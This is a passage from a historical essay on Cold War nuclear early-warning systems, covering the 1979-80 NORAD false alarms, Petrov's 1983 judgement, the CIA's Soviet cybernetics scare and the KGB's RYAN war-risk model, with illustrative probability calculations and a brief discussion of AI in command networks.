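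Several of the critics were insiders who took the Soviet threat seriously. Paul Nitze, one of the most hawkish officials of the Cold War, said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. A Pentagon review in 1978 concluded that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The Carter administration still put the option into the war plan in October 1979, under the name "launch under attack". To American planners, this meant launching after the warning but before the first impact, while in the Soviet version the launch came only after explosions.

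William Odom, an army officer on the White House security staff, wrote that autumn that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that American missiles launched on warning would hit "empty Soviet silos", since the Soviet missiles would already have left. His memorandum probably never went beyond his own superior. Two years later a government study found that launch on warning could hardly work against missiles from submarines close to the coast. Command posts might be hit only three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to warn the president, get a decision and send the order. The Reagan administration's policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, without relying on it irrevocably.

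The president kept the authority to decide throughout, so the computers stayed at level 1 on the delegation scale. But a president with a few minutes to choose would have had almost nothing to go on except the warning system's report. The time limit could therefore have had much the same effect as formal delegation, and the 1978 reviewers seem to have understood this.

### Why missiles that survive need less haste

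How much trust a warning deserves depends on how often the system is wrong and how likely an attack is. In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the White House staff, reported that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false, and that a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Suppose the satellite never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack in an ordinary year is one in a thousand, an alarm has about one chance in a thousand of being real, and any sensible leader would ignore it. In a severe crisis the chance might be one in a hundred on a single day. The same alarm would then be real with a probability of:

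0.01 / (0.01 + 1/365) ≈ 78 per cent

More than one in five such alarms would still be false. Leaders who weighed the two losses equally would fire when they were 78 per cent sure. Leaders whose missiles could survive an attack would need to be 91 per cent sure, so they would wait. Nitze's fear of a crisis was justified, because a crisis is when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm.

Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that is enough to deter an enemy, the expected loss of the other 85 per cent is no reason to launch early. American submarines at sea could also retaliate after an attack, which weakened the case for launching the Minuteman missiles early. Early launch mattered more to officers whose plans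 required the Minutemen to hit Soviet missiles and bombers before they could take off.

Surikov disputed that Soviet leaders felt so secure. In his view, the truly knowledgeable ones did not trust their communications, launch systems and missiles to survive an attack, so they preferred to strike first if war looked certain. Burr and Savranskaya report that the military sought the ability to strike first in the 1960s, but that doing so was never official doctrine and Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Surikov's view helps to explain where the Soviet Union concentrated its effort. Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order them to launch, so engineers strengthened the link between leaders and missiles. Perimeter automated the relay of the launch order, but the decision to give that order could still be left to people.

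A country's vulnerable weapons also alarmed its opponent. Soviet analysts saw in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and fairly weakly protected, and took this as a sign that Washington meant to use the missiles first. Almost everyone in the Pentagon's interviews said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Each country's way of coping with its own weakness therefore gave the other a reason to act quickly.

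Russia now says that it might launch on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data of a ballistic missile attack, and in 2024 the government extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that the procedure has changed much, since Moscow would still have little time to respond because of its geography. Perimeter has apparently survived as well. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates an Interfax report that Russia has modernised the system. It also translates a warning from Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff, that Russia would have to abandon its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first if American missiles returned to Europe.

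## Incident records: false alarms and the people who judged them

After false alarms in June 1980 sent bomber crews to their aircraft, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), shows how often the system raised an alarm by counting the conference calls that officers held in response.

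Satellites and radars sent their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup in Maryland. The satellites and some radars also sent data on submarine-launched missiles, which arrive soonest, directly to these posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's analysis with the raw data.

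| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | The president | 0 | 0 |

By early 1980 officers were holding about twelve routine calls a day and examining a possible threat two or three times a week. The routine calls followed something real, such as a heat source that looked like a rocket engine or a change in a satellite's position. Separately, NORAD staff guessed that computer faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these faults before June 1980.

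Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with real objects, while the other two were about missiles that existed only in the computers. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), written that day, the White House officer William Odom noted that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought the defence secretary and the national security adviser into the call, and had considered doing so. The following March, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the area where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the call ended after five minutes, once officers knew that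 the missiles would come down in Kamchatka.

### November 1979: a test on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The false warning came from a simulated attack, meant for testing NORAD's new computers, that had entered the live warning system.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a secret memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the warning was false, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine missiles approaching, but the radars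 were tracking none. The officers agreed in less than six minutes that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, and the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable on briefing the NATO allies, gives the same account. Later versions are more dramatic. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says the bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown and PBS could both be right, since a crew can receive a warning without changing its readiness. I would believe Brown over Kimball about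 the full alert, because Brown was reporting secretly to the president within weeks, although he had reason to make his department look competent.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow transferred its data to the regular display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

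Brown had already told Carter that a new rule on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. But in March 1980 test data entered the system as real data twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at an unfinished radar site matched a simulated missile to a real target, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. No forces reacted. Before the second test, staff had given the other command posts 72 hours' notice and opened a telephone line to them, so everyone recognised the mistake immediately.

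Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors refused for lack of money. Afterwards the government paid 16 million dollars for a test centre outside the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Washington sent a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the concern was reasonable. He wrote in an internal memorandum (State Department, 1979) that such false alerts were not rare and that officials' complacency about them disturbed him.

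### June 1980: a faulty chip

On 28 May 1980 the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the screen in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. The same fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. The timeline below follows *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which was published on Podvig's blog and reconstructs the events from official papers that disagree in places.

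| Washington time, a.m. | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | The duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | Strategic Air Command: nothing | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
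| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 land-based missiles, all already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54–2:58 | | NORAD formally reports no attack; the conference ends, then the bomber alert |

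The fault was in a message that NORAD sent constantly to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the machine that prepared the message was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so staff there could not see what they were sending to everyone else. This does not fully explain the alarm, because a stray 2 does not account for 9,000 missiles. Brown also later stated that NORAD could not make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that statement.

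Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alarm lasted 33 minutes. The senators say the duty officer called the more serious conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD had already said several times that nothing was coming. Starting the conference also set off its own checklist, so an aircraft took off in the Pacific although nobody on the call believed in the attack.

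Bomber crews went to their aircraft for a similar reason. Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert them on any indication of an attack. This was formally level 3 of the delegation scale because a person had to give the order, but it was close to level 5 in practice because the officer was not supposed to weigh the evidence first. The rule existed because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape, and a crew can switch its engines off again. Launching an attack would have taken many more steps and the approval of senior leaders.

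NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and one in Maryland showed 2,020. Crews started their engines again, although everyone had known for three days that the system was producing false numbers. NORAD rejected the data within four minutes, but the bomber alert lasted 17 minutes.

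Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a screen showing what it sent to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with direct reports from the sensors before alerting crews. Brown's report to Carter, the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), calls the situation "very serious" and warns that repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore a real one. False reports continued, as the GAO told Congress in 1985.

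The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed a training tape, so the National Security Archive placed the story in November 1979. Kimball places it in June 1980. June seems more likely to me, because that alarm ended at about three o'clock in Washington and 2,200 contains only 2s and zeros, though 250 does not. If June is right, Brzezinski was preparing for nuclear war after every command post had decided that the data were false.

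### Soviet alarms

Soviet operators also mixed training data with real warnings. Podvig recounts that on 13 January 1978 a senior Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Far East. To show how the system worked, the commander ran its main computer in training mode without telling anyone higher up. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every command post up to the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer treated the path of an American missile that operators used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm started the launch procedure.

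The famous false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, a tense time between the superpowers. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as an attack. Petrov reported a false alarm. In the popular version, he had to choose between trusting the machine and trusting his own judgement, and his choice prevented a nuclear war.

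Petrov judged the alarm false with little help from the equipment. His crew checked the computers and programs and found nothing wrong. Satellite pictures did not confirm a launch, but most of his reasons came from outside the control room. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and he did not believe the United States would start a war with a few missiles. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and he knew it raised false alarms. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

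Podvig argues that the danger was smaller than in popular accounts. Petrov's centre was at the bottom of a chain that ran through the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff. The first alarm had apparently gone all the way up automatically, so he was not the only person who could stop it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no sign that officers there were ready to believe this one or were considering acting on it. Even if they had, the most the leaders could have done was issue the preliminary command, which does not launch any missiles.

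The argument about procedure is convincing. The claim that officers higher up would have recognised the mistake anyway is weaker, because it rests partly on a lack of evidence, and Podvig describes the Soviet record as fragmentary. The military also took this alarm more seriously than others, since the commission reported to the defence minister. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the General Staff would have had an officer's judgement as well as the computer's warning, and the radars would have needed several more minutes to contradict them. By not confirming it, Petrov removed one reason for others to make a mistake, though he probably did not save the world single-handedly.

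### An order that almost everyone ignored

The cases above involved warnings, but in the mid-1970s a technical fault in a Soviet machine generated an order to go on combat alert. The order reached the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, from the central post down to the divisions. Podvig reports that of about thirty posts, only one, a division, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did nothing.

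One in thirty sounds reassuring, but it depends on what the order is. Suppose each post independently has a one in thirty chance of obeying a false order. The chance that at least one of them obeys is:

1 − (29/30)^30 ≈ 64 per cent

A mistaken alert at one division does little harm, but a mistaken launch could start a war. A single incident can't establish the true rate, and officers would surely hesitate more over a launch. Still, the calculation explains why the Soviet Union made launches physically impossible in peacetime rather than relying only on officers' doubts. It is also unclear how the other posts recognised the mistake. If they simply distrusted automatic orders, some might have ignored a genuine one.

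### Why people doubted the machines

American and Soviet officers knew that their equipment was unreliable. Podvig lists this knowledge among the things that kept the Soviet Union safe, because operators who expected malfunctions tended to blame them for ambiguous signals. Officers also knew the political situation, which the computers did not take into account. Soviet procedure let leaders wait for explosions before launching, so nobody had to act on a doubtful alarm.

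Doubt about an alarm kept people from acting only where they could risk being wrong. Officers at Strategic Air Command had the same reasons for doubt as their colleagues at the Pentagon, but they sent the bomber crews out anyway, because they could have lost the bombers by waiting.

Having other sources also helped the officers. The test attack of November 1979 was realistic enough to mislead NORAD's staff at first, but officers exposed it by checking satellites and radars that had not received the test data. The June numbers were so crude that they were almost recognizable as false on their own. A fault that put the same believable attack on every screen would have been much harder to spot.

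Engineers can make a warning system more reliable, but then people have less reason to doubt it. In the earlier example of a severe crisis, with a one in a hundred chance of attack that day and one false alarm a year, an alarm was about 78 per cent likely to be real, so leaders who needed to be 91 per cent sure would wait. If engineers reduce the false alarms to one in ten years, the figure becomes:

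0.01 / (0.01 + 1/3650) ≈ 97 per cent

The same leaders would now fire. False alarms have become ten times rarer, but any false alarm during such a crisis would start a war, whereas before none would have. The numbers are invented. The leaders reason correctly from what they know, but they are wrong to act on a single source alone. Real officers are unlikely to do this arithmetic, but a long run without mistakes could affect them similarly, and laboratory studies of automation bias test whether it does.

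Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* applies the point to artificial intelligence. In June 1980 officers gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers, even though they had satellite and radar data that showed no attack. Podvig asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. Telephoning NORAD might not have resolved the question if nobody there knew how the program had reached its result. He concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than the technology. The 1980 alarms fit that conclusion, but a program that merged every sensor into one picture would also change the design, because officers would no longer have separate reports to check it against.

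### What is missing from the record

These are only the alarms that were recorded and later released. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 for more than thirty years, and Brown had told Carter that the department should make its repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The Soviet record is thinner, with almost no documents, and relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but he has no full list to check this against.

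Memoirists can also exaggerate. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase to confer with the military. Podvig doubts that he did, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

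Every alarm on record ended harmlessly, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the four American threat assessment conferences had carried a one in five chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 41 per cent chance that all four ended harmlessly. The true risk was surely far lower, but we know that from how officers handled the alarms, and they might have acted differently in other circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that a false alarm could have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Soviet missiles were in the air in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed.

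The incident records include no real attack, so they cannot show whether people could tell a false warning from a true one. An officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right each time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray and erroneous data, but they left the question open.

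## Intelligence files: what each side believed about the other's computers

Analysts who tried to judge a rival's computers depended on published plans, spies and inference. They could not check their conclusions as officers could during a false alarm, by telephoning another command post and comparing screens. In the early 1960s a group at the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union was about to run its economy by computer. Twenty years later the KGB used a computer to estimate how tempted the United States might be to launch a surprise attack.

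### A briefing interrupted

John Ford led a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 he spoke at the house of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to a group that included the attorney general, Robert Kennedy. Slava Gerovitch, whose article in Baltic Worlds is the main account of the episode, writes that Ford held the group's attention with talk of a "fundamentally cybernetic strategy in the construction of communism" before news arrived that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba.

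Officials asked to hear the rest of Ford's talk even during the missile crisis. Two days after the unfinished talk, Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, the president's special assistant. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position. He argued that the communist countries had a joint programme for winning the Cold War with cybernetics, and that the United States had neither a programme nor a philosophy. On 20 October Schlesinger told Robert Kennedy that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage", with computers running whole groups of industries by 1970. If Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". In November he raised the issue with the president, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel to compare the two countries' efforts.

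Ford reasoned much like Ernest Kolman, who had told a Moscow audience in 1954 that cybernetics must be worth having because the West was paying for it. Soviet scientists then promoted the subject for years, and Ford treated their enthusiasm as proof that it was a weapon.

### What the CIA claimed and what existed

Ford had real documents to work from. The Party had put cybernetics into its programme in 1961, and Soviet scientists had published a book that month called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. An American reviewer suggested that Khrushchev might have been counting on cybernetics when he said he would "bury" the West. The CIA kept warning about Soviet cybernetics for years after the missile crisis. In February 1964 it sent a secret report to about a hundred people across the government, and that July the CIA (1964) finished a 67-page study of Soviet research on artificial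 intelligence. The table compares three of its claims with what Gerovitch found.

| CIA report | Claim | Soviet reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were drawing up the Moscow centre of a national information system, on a site already chosen | The institute responsible occupied a few rooms and had no computer |
| 1965 | Regional links would join "satellite" computer centres by 1967 | The institute received its first computer in 1967 |
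| 1966 | 350 computer centres might become nodes in the government's "nervous system" | Most centres had a single machine, and no network joined them |

The figure of 350 centres comes from the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), which is more careful than its reputation suggests. It says the count rose from 240 to 350 during 1965, but a footnote explains that the extra 110 were "built or identified" that year. A centre running since 1960 would therefore have counted as growth if an analyst first read about it in 1965. The report also says the Soviet Union was still at an early stage of work on the network.

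The report's account of a conference on automatic control, which opened in Odessa in September 1965, contradicts Schlesinger's forecast that whole industries would be under closed-loop control by 1970. In closed-loop control, the computer adjusts the process itself. American visitors thought that most Soviet computer control was still at the planning stage, or used the machine only to process and display data for a human controller, and was not "in the closed-loop control stage". The report also correctly identifies the main Soviet weakness as producing good computers in quantity, not designing them.

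So by 1966 the CIA had much of the evidence it needed to discount the threat. Yet the report's summary describes a "marked acceleration" of Soviet efforts and calls the unified network the most significant application under discussion. Gerovitch thinks the analysts mistook the hopes of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. That seems right, and the mistake is easy to make from published sources. Glushkov and his colleagues wrote about a national network partly to persuade officials to pay for one, so the plans looked grandest in print while the government had agreed to very little.

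Other Americans read the same kind of material more calmly. After a scientific visit to the Soviet Union in 1959, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, began translating Soviet writing on computers. According to *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American periodicals, RAND's translators used only open publications and realised that some Soviet claims in them were deliberate misinformation. Their journal, *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, covered machines, programs and people, and anecdotal evidence suggests that Soviet engineers read it to learn what was happening in their own country.

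### The experts' verdict

Wiesner was a good choice to judge the scare because he had headed the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor. His panel, under the biophysicist Walter Rosenblith, included the mathematician John Tukey and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. It met several times in 1963, until Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study.

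Arrow thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research (mathematical work on running organisations) that American companies were already doing. He said the Soviet Union collected enormous amounts of economic data, but "nobody has really been able to figure out how to make good use" of it. He did not want the United States to copy the idea. He thought better information would improve economic policy more than computers would, and that computers might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

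Gerovitch presents these remarks as part of the panel's evaluation, but they come from a letter Arrow wrote on 1 November 1962 to Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser. Kennedy did not ask for the panel until 28 November. The remarks are therefore a good economist's opinion of the claims, formed before the panel's year-long investigation. The later history of Soviet planning shows that Arrow was right.

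Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who worked with the panel, recalled in his 1991 memoirs that it had called the CIA's thick report "a fairy story". He was writing with hindsight, but Wiesner also called the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme". When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

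### Did the scare pay for American computing?

Simon also joked that if the panel had confirmed the danger, AI researchers in the United States could have had as much money as they wanted for years. From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded them generously anyway, paying for Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, and for other work on artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the leading researchers there, remembered it as "heaven", with more money than his group could spend.

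The case for a connection rests on timing and a small circle of people. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist from MIT, ran ARPA's computing office. He had worked closely with Rosenblith and another panel member, George Miller, and divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office in the White House, so he must have heard about the scare.

Ford's briefing cannot explain Licklider's appointment to ARPA, because he took up the post in October 1962, the same month as the briefing. Nor did he need the briefing to make his case. He had published his plan for people and computers to work as partners in 1960. He recalled telling Pentagon officials that command and control was a problem of getting people and computers to work together, and that it was ridiculous for commanders to wait while a machine processed jobs in batches. SAGE, in which officers worked directly at computer screens, had already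 made that argument familiar. The panel of experts had also told the White House that there was nothing to fear.

Gerovitch claims only that research received a significant boost "at the time" and that the scare drew science administrators' attention to work on people and machines. He quotes no official who approved ARPA's money because of Soviet cybernetics. Unless such evidence turns up, it seems most likely that ARPA would have spent about the same without Ford, though the scare may have made a few conversations easier.

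There is better evidence that fear of Soviet computers led to funding for research on them. The CIA had its special branch. Wiesner, though sceptical, sponsored further research by George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré who had warned him of a coming "computer-gap". ARPA later paid RAND for a survey of two Soviet institutes, and Kassel (1971), in *Soviet Cybernetics Research*, reported the "apparent failure, at least for the present" of the grand design for managing the whole economy automatically. He found that automation was succeeding, with reservations, in individual industrial units. Schlesinger had expected the Soviet Union to be far ahead by 1970.

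The scare may even have hurt American cybernetics. Heinz von Foerster, a leading figure in the field, recalled that the funding agencies "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could". Gerovitch suggests that the word had come to sound communist. Wiener's pacifism, which had led the FBI to put him under surveillance, probably added to the problem. Researchers could get funding for similar ideas if they described them as time-sharing or artificial intelligence.

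### The American network seen from Moscow

In 1963 Licklider wrote to the research groups he funded, whose computers could not exchange data, and urged them to adopt common standards. Robert Taylor, who headed the same office later in the decade, turned this idea into a project to link the computers. The first few joined the ARPANET at the end of 1969.

According to Viktor Glushkov, news of this project persuaded the Soviet leadership to look at a national network again. The dates fit his account, since the commission that revived OGAS worked in the late 1960s and the Politburo met in October 1970. Soviet scientists were also well informed. The CIA's 1966 report cites an American expert who found that Soviet authors knew foreign work on the logical design of computers very well, and often learned of it surprisingly quickly. The monthly Soviet abstract journal on cybernetics was full of references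 to Western machines.

So the American lead that Glushkov reported was real. But his account is the only evidence of its effect, and he had a motive for stressing it, because an American network was his best argument for a Soviet one. If it did reopen the question of a Soviet network, it had little influence on the decision, since the Politburo still refused the economic models and the new committee.

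The American example could not have helped him there, because ARPANET only let research groups share computers and was no evidence that a network could help plan an economy. Rivalry with the United States had more effect on the choice of machines, because the American lead was easy to measure and Soviet leaders could respond by copying IBM without changing who made which decisions.

### RYAN: a score for the danger of war

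From the late 1970s the KGB used a computer model to estimate the danger of an American attack. It was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Officials declassified the review in 2015 with many passages blacked out, including most of those that identify its sources.

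The board dates the model's development to the mid-1970s and its first use to 1979. The KGB told the Politburo that relations between the superpowers had become too complicated to assess without it. Military and economic specialists chose 40,000 weighted data items based on the factors they believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures. Gosplan supplied secret data on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves, so the KGB received the kind of economic information that Glushkov had wanted planners to share.

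The program then expressed Soviet military, economic and political strength as a percentage of American strength.

| Score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 100 | The United States, by definition |
| 70 | The Soviet Union would have a comfortable margin |
| 60 | The Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | Below this, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

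The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on the model. One of the board's unnamed sources said that if the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A passage whose source is also blacked out says that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first, within a few weeks.

A single number from 40,000 items looks objective, but the weights largely determine it. Suppose there were only three items, and the Soviet Union had as many missiles as the United States, 120 per cent of its steel and 10 per cent of its computers. With equal weights the score would be:

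(100 + 120 + 10) / 3 ≈ 77

That is comfortably safe. If the specialists gave computers two thirds of the weight and split the rest equally, the same countries would produce:

100/6 + 120/6 + 10 × 2/3 ≈ 43

That is close to the danger line. These items and weights are invented because the real ones are still unknown, but any index of this kind has the same weakness. Specialists who drew their factors from the Second World War would presumably have given heavy industry a lot of weight, though a nuclear missile attack would be over before steel output mattered.

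The score could also fall without any Soviet loss. A country at 60 would drop to 45 if it stood still while its rival grew by a third, and to 40 if the rival then grew by another eighth. The United States was rearming quickly in the early 1980s. In the model, this growth raised the danger of an American attack, because the KGB had assumed from the start that a clearly superior United States might strike. The board did not know the individual items, though they reportedly included political factors, so it is unclear whether any of them measured what American leaders intended.

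The board did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no sign that military plans depended on the score, or that the leaders had decided what to do if it reached 40. RYAN therefore only reported, which is level 1 of the delegation scale. The board suspected that the leaders took the model seriously, because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. This was a guess based on their education, and Soviet engineers could distrust a computer as much as anyone else.

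Some of the human estimates made alongside the model were also wrong. NATO began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. The board gives their true range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

### Agents who were told to find signs

The computer was one part of a larger search, also called RYAN. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, describes how the Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 and started collecting signs of preparations for a surprise attack. The KGB instructed its stations abroad, called residencies, to look for these signs, and the one in the United States had to create a large new unit to do so.

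An order like this produces warning signs whether or not anybody is planning a war. Suppose each of ten residencies checks 40 things a week, such as how late the lights stay on in a defence ministry, and each thing looks unusual one week in twenty by chance. Each residency will find about two oddities a week, and Moscow, which received no such reports before it asked, will receive about a thousand a year. Headquarters cannot tell this from a real build-up unless it also asks how many checks found nothing unusual.

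Officers also had little reason to report that all was quiet. Oleg Gordievsky, second in command of the KGB's London residency while secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues passed on alarming details they did not believe, and that Moscow, alarmed, demanded more. He is the best-known witness to the programme, and the board relied on him among others. His account is consistent with the officers' incentives, though he was mainly describing what he saw in London.

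The United States made the search easier. American agencies ran double agents, who pretended to spy for the Soviet Union and handed over material their controllers had chosen. The FBI noted that some of this material could be read as implying that the United States could strike first and intended to. The people who prepared it had apparently not connected it with what Moscow was looking for.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft left their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet officers had watched such exercises before, but this time the Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. An exercise is meant to resemble the real thing, so an agent with a list of preparations for war would have found several of them under way. A rehearsal had similarly misled NORAD's staff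 in November 1979 until officers checked satellite data, but Moscow had no instrument that could show what NATO's commanders intended.

### How afraid were the Soviet leaders?

Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, which presents East German and KGB files on RYAN, notes that some rank the scare close to the Cuban missile crisis and others see it as far less dramatic. Most of those files date from 1984 or later and do not discuss Able Archer, so they are better evidence of how the programme worked than of the mood from night to night in November 1983. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior people in the Politburo, the military and intelligence feared a Western first strike to varying degrees.

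In May and August 1984, American analysts at first told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that talk of war was propaganda. The board found this far too confident. The analysts had assumed that any Soviet unit they had no information about was not on alert. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, found it hard to believe that anyone could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea of such an attack was absurd.

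The board recommended asking two questions about each explanation: how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. If there is only a one in five chance that the other side is afraid, but ignoring real fear would do fifty times as much harm as taking a bluff seriously, then caution is the better choice by a wide margin:

0.2 × 50 = 10, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The CIA could have used the same argument in reverse to support its warnings about Soviet cybernetics, so the argument needs some care. It can justify a response to any threat if someone imagines a large enough harm, and Schlesinger's "we are finished" described a very large one. The comparison helps most where the cautious choice requires little, such as making an exercise look less like an attack.

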